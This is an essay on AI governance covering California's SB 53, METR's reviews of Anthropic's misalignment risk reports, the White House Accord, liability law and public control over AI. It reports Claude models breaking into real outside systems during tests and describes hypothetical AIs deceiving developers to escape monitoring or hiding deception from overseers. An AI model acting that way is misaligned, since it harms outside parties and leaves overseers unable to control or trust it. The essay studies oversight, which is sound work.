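California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Lawmakers narrowed some categories to cases of actual harm, according to the state Assembly's analysis of the bill.

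This leaves out some near misses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. Anthropic disclosed the incidents anyway.

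Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search left out another set of transcripts, which contained the fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap only while gathering material for an outside review by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, before the reviewers had read anything. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

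Companies also have an interest in how others interpret an incident. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic told Congress the break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better.

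The public will learn little from California's official reports. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services has to publish only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027. Legislators and federal officials may see more, because the attorney general and the office can pass reports to them.

Whistleblowers can report what a company leaves out. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that making a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who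 reports through it.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. They would not cover an engineer on the advertising team who discovered that colleagues had slanted the assistant's political answers, and the slant would not count as a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but slanting answers doesn't breach SB 53 unless the company has misled the public about its safety work.

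### Which harms to democracy and autonomy the rules reach

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
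- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Robodebt, one of the best-documented cases of automated injustice, would fall outside the definition even if a frontier model had run it. The scheme took less than US$1 billion in total, through hundreds of thousands of notices over four years rather than in a single incident. To qualify, the notices would also have had to amount to something like theft or extortion.

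A hidden loyalty could also fall outside it. If an employee secretly trained a model to obey him, that would be an unauthorized modification of its weights, but the company would have to report it only after a death or injury. If the chief executive ordered the training, the modification might not even be unauthorized. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and that exclusion covers much of what Anthropic and the Defense Department were arguing about.

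The New York and Illinois laws also define catastrophe largely by deaths and property damage, so they have much the same gaps. The European code goes further by requiring every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

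| Harm | European code | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leading model covertly shifts voters' opinions | Yes, as harmful manipulation | No |
| A campaign does the same with a small open model | Probably not, as the model is below the threshold | No |
| Flattery or lost skills weaken people's judgement | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | No |
| An agency wrongly stops people's benefits | Not directly; other parts of the Act cover such systems | No |
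| Insiders use a model to seize power | Partly, through loss of control and cyberattacks | Only if it leads to mass casualties or huge property damage through one of the three acts |
| Governments gradually stop needing their citizens | Hardly, since no single model causes it | No |

The second row matters because Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. A threshold based on computing power is therefore a poor way to find persuasive models, though it is a reasonable way to find models that might help build a weapon.

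Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, argue that the AI Act and similar rules deal with individual harms but neglect damage to democratic institutions. This criticism is too harsh on the European code, which names manipulation, but it fits SB 53 well. They propose a severity score for each AI system used in automated political advertising, synthetic news or chatbots aimed at voters. If the score was too high, committees that include affected communities could order changes or a shutdown. The scheme would reach the campaign chatbots that other rules miss. But nobody has tested the score on real failures, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit they have no clear way to choose legitimate community representatives.

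The agency makes the benefits decision, so rules for developers are also the wrong way to address an unfair one. The Stimson Center proposes that federal agencies publish inventories of the AI they use in decisions, with the criteria, known limitations and ways to appeal. A named official would have to review each life-altering decision and record the reasons. That would give the woman with irregular shifts something to challenge, but the earlier evidence on human review suggests that the official's signature alone would not protect her.

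### What METR could and couldn't confirm about Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports about its own models. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long and rates the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities and are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed.

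In October, METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not on trust in the company's safeguards or alignment training.

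They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating. If the models are safe mainly because they are not very capable, the conclusion might not hold for the next model.

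Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Access has since improved. Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and gave up any veto over METR's risk analysis.

Two more METR documents from November show what closer access can add to a review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

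The public can't check that judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping rival developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms. Better access helped METR learn more, but readers had to trust more of its findings without seeing the evidence.

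In Bovens's terms, METR is a forum that can question Anthropic and pass judgement on it but can't impose consequences. If the next review found a serious danger, Anthropic would decide what to do about it.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, would extend outside auditing to more of the industry. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The original text had no deadlines, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones the companies accepted in December:

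| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a review by an independent board committee |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. None of the listed commitments mentions democracy or autonomy. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that the administration was considering whether to give the Accord legal force.

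The government has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. It has kept the process confidential. In a letter on 9 September, advocates including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the president to publish the framework. Without the text, citizens can't tell what officials look for or whether a company has passed.

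### Paperwork without consequences

Critics say a company can satisfy these rules by writing documents. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. No inspector checks whether a company follows its framework.

The documents have some legal force. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about following it. This is a real improvement over voluntary commitments, which can't be enforced.

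Making companies' safety commitments legally binding also gives them a reason to promise less. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Amodei says the arrangement is needed for flexibility. Both can be right, since a company that expects its understanding of the risks to change will avoid legal commitments it may regret. Legislators could solve this by setting minimum contents for the framework, but they would need to know which precautions work.

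Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. METR had no equivalent of accounting rules to check Anthropic's claims against, so it had to judge whether the whole argument was convincing. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that other researchers can help develop the standards. This conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting it.

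### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, who may be reluctant to risk losing a client. Outside reviewers can have other weaknesses too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to decline the audit.

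People also move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, and explained in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. His move could strengthen outside scrutiny because he knows the company from the inside, but it could also weaken it because he may have to judge former colleagues.

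METR's record is a partial reply. Its October review included conclusions that Anthropic would surely have preferred to avoid, and METR published them even though the company still held a veto. But a system that depends on the company's permission is fragile. A law could have a regulator choose the auditor, pay for the work through a levy on all large developers and protect the auditor's right to publish. Whether Illinois's audits improve on METR's arrangement will depend on details like these, and no results will be available before 2028.

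### Small companies and conflicting laws

The current American rules are unlikely to crush start-ups, because the main duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer that trains a frontier model in California must still report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, respect whistleblower protections and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. These duties are a small burden for any developer that can pay for 10^26 calculations. The exemption's main weakness is that a small company could produce a dangerous model, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that further legislation may then be necessary. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the thresholds.

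Different state laws create duplicate work, but they don't contradict each other. A company that discovers an incident in 2027 could have three days to tell New York and 15 to tell California, on different forms, and it can meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule.

A single national law would be simpler, and one state's rules can't suit everyone a model affects. The dispute is about what would replace the state laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) describes a proposal to override them without creating a new regulator; the proposal had not become law by July. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which leaked in October. Calvin says the bill contains good provisions but would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard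 for the government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz doubts that the bill would clearly be better than passing nothing.

If Congress overrode the state laws and left only the Accord, Americans would lose the few enforceable duties on developers. A federal law that kept those duties and added audits with consequences would be better than either the state laws or the Accord.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit capabilities

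On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a stronger measure than disclosure, in which AI companies would agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people's abilities and show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

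They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. A better model that gives each one 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. The score is easy to calculate and hard to dispute once everyone agrees on the test text.

But a perplexity limit could miss the abilities that matter most for democracy. Persuasiveness depends heavily on post-training, as the two versions of GPT-4o showed, so a company could stay under the limit and still train its model to persuade voters or run a network of fake accounts. Altman and Brockman do say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which is more directly related to the danger but much harder to measure.

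OpenAI argues that limits have to apply to everyone so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It says it suspended work on its strongest models for a time in September, "at a real competitive cost". This disadvantage would also make a voluntary agreement unstable, because each company would gain by quietly exceeding the limit while the others kept to it.

Existing law could enforce part of the proposal now. If OpenAI wrote a capability limit into the framework it publishes under SB 53, breaking the limit would expose it to a fine, but of only $1 million. The European Commission could restrict a model that posed a serious systemic risk, but only in the EU market, and the company could still use the model internally elsewhere. Neither measure would bind a developer in China. For an agreement to hold, governments would need the power to inspect data centres, test unreleased models and halt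 a training run. Altman and Brockman have not said whether OpenAI would accept being subject to those powers.

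## Remedies after harm, and the public's say over deployment

Audits and incident reports are supposed to prevent harm. When they fail, people can seek compensation or try to get a decision reversed, and voters can try to stop a use of AI. Courts are fairly good at compensating one person for one loss, but can do little for a public whose elections or debates have got worse.

### How a liability claim works

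Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. A claimant usually has to get through five steps:

| Step | A man wrongly refused a benefit | Voters misled by a fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | The agency must decide his claim correctly | Nobody owes voters a general duty to keep debate honest |
| Fault or defect | The agency did not check whose record it had | The fake's author lied, but much political lying is legal |
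| Causation | Without the mistake, he would have got the money | No voter can prove that the fake changed their vote |
| Damage | A year's lost benefit | No financial loss |
| Compensation | €6,000, plus interest | No obvious sum |

Suppose the agency refused him €500 a month because its AI system confused him with someone of the same name. He can prove every step, but he would probably appeal to a tribunal, which is cheaper than suing. The American law professor Gabriel Weil also points out in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the law shields many governments from lawsuits.

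Suppose two million people watch a fabricated recording of a minister promising to abolish pensions, and it changes the votes of 1% of them. That is 20,000 votes, enough to decide many elections. But a viewer who sues has only a 1% chance of being among the people it influenced, and civil courts normally require a probability of more than 50%. The minister could sue for defamation, but her damages would compensate for the harm to her reputation, not the harm to the election.

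This case is also unusually simple because it involves one fake and one author. When citizens flood an agency with honest comments that AI helped them draft, nobody does anything wrong. Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, but even he thinks election interference and misinformation are unlikely to give anyone a legal claim.

Regulators can sometimes act without a claimant. The US Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, $6 million for disguising where the calls came from. It did not have to prove that the calls had kept any voter at home. A state jury later acquitted him of criminal charges over the same calls.

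### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. National governments have until the same day to write it into their own law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update can make an old AI system count as a new product.

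*Liability for defective products* (2024), a directive of the European Parliament and Council, treats software, including AI that people use online, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. Two rules help people who can't see inside an AI system. If a company withholds evidence that it has to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Companies also remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce, and they can't avoid liability through their terms of use.

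However, the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, but financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't count on their own. So the man who was denied his benefit couldn't claim under the directive, and neither could someone whose AI agent wasted their savings. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about companies that sell agents under their own brand.

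Someone who has a breakdown because of a chatbot might have a claim. But the directive also excludes "information" from its definition of a product, so lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's answers are information or the behaviour of software.

Testing is another gap. A company escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, which could protect a developer whose unreleased model breaks into someone's systems. Such incidents have intensified the European debate about responsibility during testing, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

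The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. Where national law allowed such claims, the directive could have helped victims of discrimination, whom the product liability rules leave out. It would not have helped a misled electorate, because a claimant would still have had to show a loss.

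The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president split over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want a new liability law, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act relies mostly on duties and fines, and fines don't compensate the people harmed.

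### Bills in the United States

American liability law comes mostly from the states, and claimants often have to prove negligence. Two bills in Congress would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about those systems. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse unless enacted before this Congress ends in January 2027.

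California has made a smaller change. Since January 2026, a company there that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the defense the airline in the earlier example tried to use, but claimants still have to prove the rest of their case.

### Charging for disasters that nobody could pay for

Compensation is impossible after human extinction, and a trillion-dollar award for a smaller disaster would bankrupt any AI company before most victims were paid. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks after a near miss.

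He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, tricks people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying such a deceptive system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average:

*0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion*

The company would pay that amount in punitive damages, which works out to $20 million for each participant on top of the $100,000. A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to reduce the larger risk in advance.

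American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the actual harm or more would be constitutional. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the harm. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the full proposal, Weil also says that no precedent exists for basing punitive damages on a disaster that never happened, so legislation is the more likely route. He was still presenting the framework as a proposal in February 2026.

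The amount also depends almost entirely on the jury's guess at the risk. If the jury chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the company would owe $200 million, and at 2% it would owe $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has better evidence because it has seen how one system failed. He is right about the jury's advantage, but a jury has to name a sum, while a regulator can order a cheap precaution without settling whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%.

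Companies might also prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore award the extra damages only where precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. He accepts that his scheme works badly for disasters that come without warning.

He would also require developers to carry insurance that rises with their models' capabilities. A company could not deploy its model unless it found an insurer willing to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself. This would add a more cautious decision-maker, but it would also give private insurers much of the power of a licensing agency, without any duty to consult the public.

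The proposal would do little to protect democracy. It would not create a legal claim for election interference, and gradual disempowerment may never produce a near miss that injures somebody.

### Rights to an explanation and human review

People who want a decision changed may do better with procedural rights. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when the effects are legal or similarly serious. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Under the first two exceptions, people can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An agency will usually rely on the third exception, which requires suitable safeguards but not necessarily these three.

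The word "solely" leaves a large gap, since an agency can have an official approve each case. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in 2023 by ruling that the German company SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on its credit scores. That ruling could help the woman with irregular shifts, because the official in her case relied heavily on a score. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable account of how a system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

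Article 86 of the AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision. If a decision made using a listed high-risk system seriously affects someone, they can ask whoever used the system what role it played and what the main elements of the decision were. The list includes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, so the woman could learn that the agency had relied on her annual earnings, which she needs to know to dispute the debt. But Article 86 doesn't require anyone to cancel, pause or reconsider the debt. It is also unclear how far people can use Article 86 yet, because it depends on the high-risk classification and amendments in 2026 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

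Neither article helps a misled electorate. The AI Act lists some systems for influencing votes as high-risk. But Article 86 covers decisions that somebody else makes about a person, so it doesn't cover a voter's own decision, even if a chatbot persuaded her.

These rights also leave it to each person to find the mistake and complain. As Robodebt showed, an agency can lose individual appeals and keep the system running. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* argues that effective challenges require the freedom to organize, separation of powers, and independent sources of information for the public. A group claim by everyone whose annual earnings figures the agency had misused could challenge the rule itself, as the Robodebt class action eventually did.

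### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

A regulator can demand evidence that no individual could get. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in a probe it began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each company received 50 pages of demands for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them.

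The FTC's probe relies on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertised safeguards it did not have could face serious legal trouble, and Anthropic has told investors that the probe could force it to change how it designs its models. But a company that is honest with its customers can still contribute to a flood of AI-generated comments, which would be hard to address through a consumer protection case.

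Anthropic also warned investors that it would probably face more government scrutiny than its rivals. Curi thinks the focus on its executives appears to confirm this. The administration's dispute with the company over military contracts makes that suspicion reasonable, though the subpoena to OpenAI is some evidence against it. Outsiders can't observe the FTC's motives, so better evidence will be whether it asks comparable companies the same questions and publishes its reasons for any penalty.

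### What the public can decide

The measures described so far begin with a harm or a suspected violation. Voters and their representatives can also decide in advance whether and how companies may deploy AI, and the methods for doing so give them different kinds of choice.

| Method | What the public can decide | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | Through the legislature, the conditions for release | Officials judge each model |
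| Citizens' assembly | What to recommend on one question | Governments can ignore it |
| Council of Europe convention | Through national governments, which duties to accept | No international court for individual complaints |
| Local vote on a data centre | Whether or how a company may build there | The company can build elsewhere |
| National ban | Through the legislature, which systems nobody may build | Stops at the border |

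**Licensing** would require a company to satisfy a regulator before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a drug. The European and state laws for frontier developers don't go this far. Weil objects that no regulator can write rules that would make arbitrarily capable AI safe, because nobody knows how. That is a good argument against a licence that certifies safety, but a regulator could also refuse a licence for the same reason. Licences for particular uses, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits, would address harms that depend more on what an agency uses a model for than on how capable the model is.

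**Citizens' assemblies** bring together people chosen largely at random, give them time and expert evidence, and ask for recommendations. Their record is mixed. An Irish assembly recommended legalizing abortion, and voters agreed by about two to one in 2018. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes that came from another assembly's proposals, which the government had reworded. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. Assemblies seem to have the most influence when a binding vote follows, though voters may still disagree with them.

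OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to shape AI, but said the results would not bind it. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, found that the programme assumed participation should scale up, concern a single model and produce abstract principles that people agree on. A group that objects to having the model at all has no obvious place in such a process. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a scale of "Democracy Levels" for judging how democratic such decisions are, which could at least make it harder to present a consultation as public control.

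The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to describing the harm that liability does not cover. It requires governments that ratify it to protect democratic processes, including people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. It takes effect after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Governments have wide discretion over how to apply it to companies, and it exempts activities that protect national security.

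**Local votes** gave Americans their most direct say over AI deployment in 2026. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures in 10 states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the results are weaker evidence of whether voters want advanced AI. Towns that block a data centre also have no say over the models a company trains elsewhere.

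Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the definitions would criminalize some of today's AI, which is a serious problem for a bill that most people would read as a ban on future systems. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

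### The case against more public control

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes giving more people a direct role in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation is not needed for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions and takes so many resources that it creates injustices. He also thinks it has moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would instead make existing government agencies more democratic.

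The objection about cost is strong, because the people AI harms most often have the least time and money to attend meetings. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) accepts this and suggests paying participants and finding other ways to represent those who can't take part. *The urban right to AI* (2026) adds that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and that the cost of consultation on AI should be compared with the cost of repairing a harmful system later.

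A local vote to reject a data centre can reflect a moral blind spot, because residents have little reason to consider patients elsewhere who might benefit from research done at the centre. The company proposing it also has little reason to consider the residents' water. This is an argument for deciding such questions at a level that includes both the residents and the patients.

Wielinga and Buijsman's main reply is that AI systems outside people's control can dominate them, however good the results. They also cite an experiment in which people could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Participants judged the process fairer, even though 80% of the groups left the division unchanged.

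A more cynical reading of that result is that consultation makes people feel better without changing anything. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that participation in AI governance often works this way, with institutions carefully documenting what communities tell them and then doing what they had planned. Unlike a community that an agency merely consults, the participants in the experiment could have changed the division.

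Critics also point out that voters know little about AI and have little reason to learn, since one vote almost never decides an election. *The urban right to AI* answers that residents should set the aims, limits and acceptable risks, while experts handle the technical details. This division works better for a camera system in a park than for a frontier model, because people need some idea of how large a risk is before they can decide whether to accept it, and a frontier model's risks are harder to estimate. An assembly can give its hundred or so members time to learn, but everyone else then has to trust the judgment of people they don't know.

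Organized interests can capture a public process too. AI companies and their investors can outspend almost anyone on elections, and a developer that runs a consultation chooses whom to invite. The data-centre votes suggest that money is less decisive when the issue is visible and local. Rules on model testing are neither visible nor local, so they are easier to capture.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratizing AI may have drawbacks but think many of the sceptics' arguments rest on misconceptions. Himmelreich's claim that existing institutions are enough fits some uses of AI much better than others. Parliaments already have authority over benefits agencies, and *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that participation is a poor substitute for law when the state uses coercion. Even in government, Wielinga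 and Buijsman note, Dutch civil servants have often introduced algorithms without any decision by elected politicians, so parliaments would need to use that authority.

The claim is much weaker for the release of a frontier model. No American agency has to approve the release, and the European Commission can restrict a model but doesn't have to approve it first. Making existing agencies more democratic would give the public little say over a release until a legislature gives one of them the power to refuse it.
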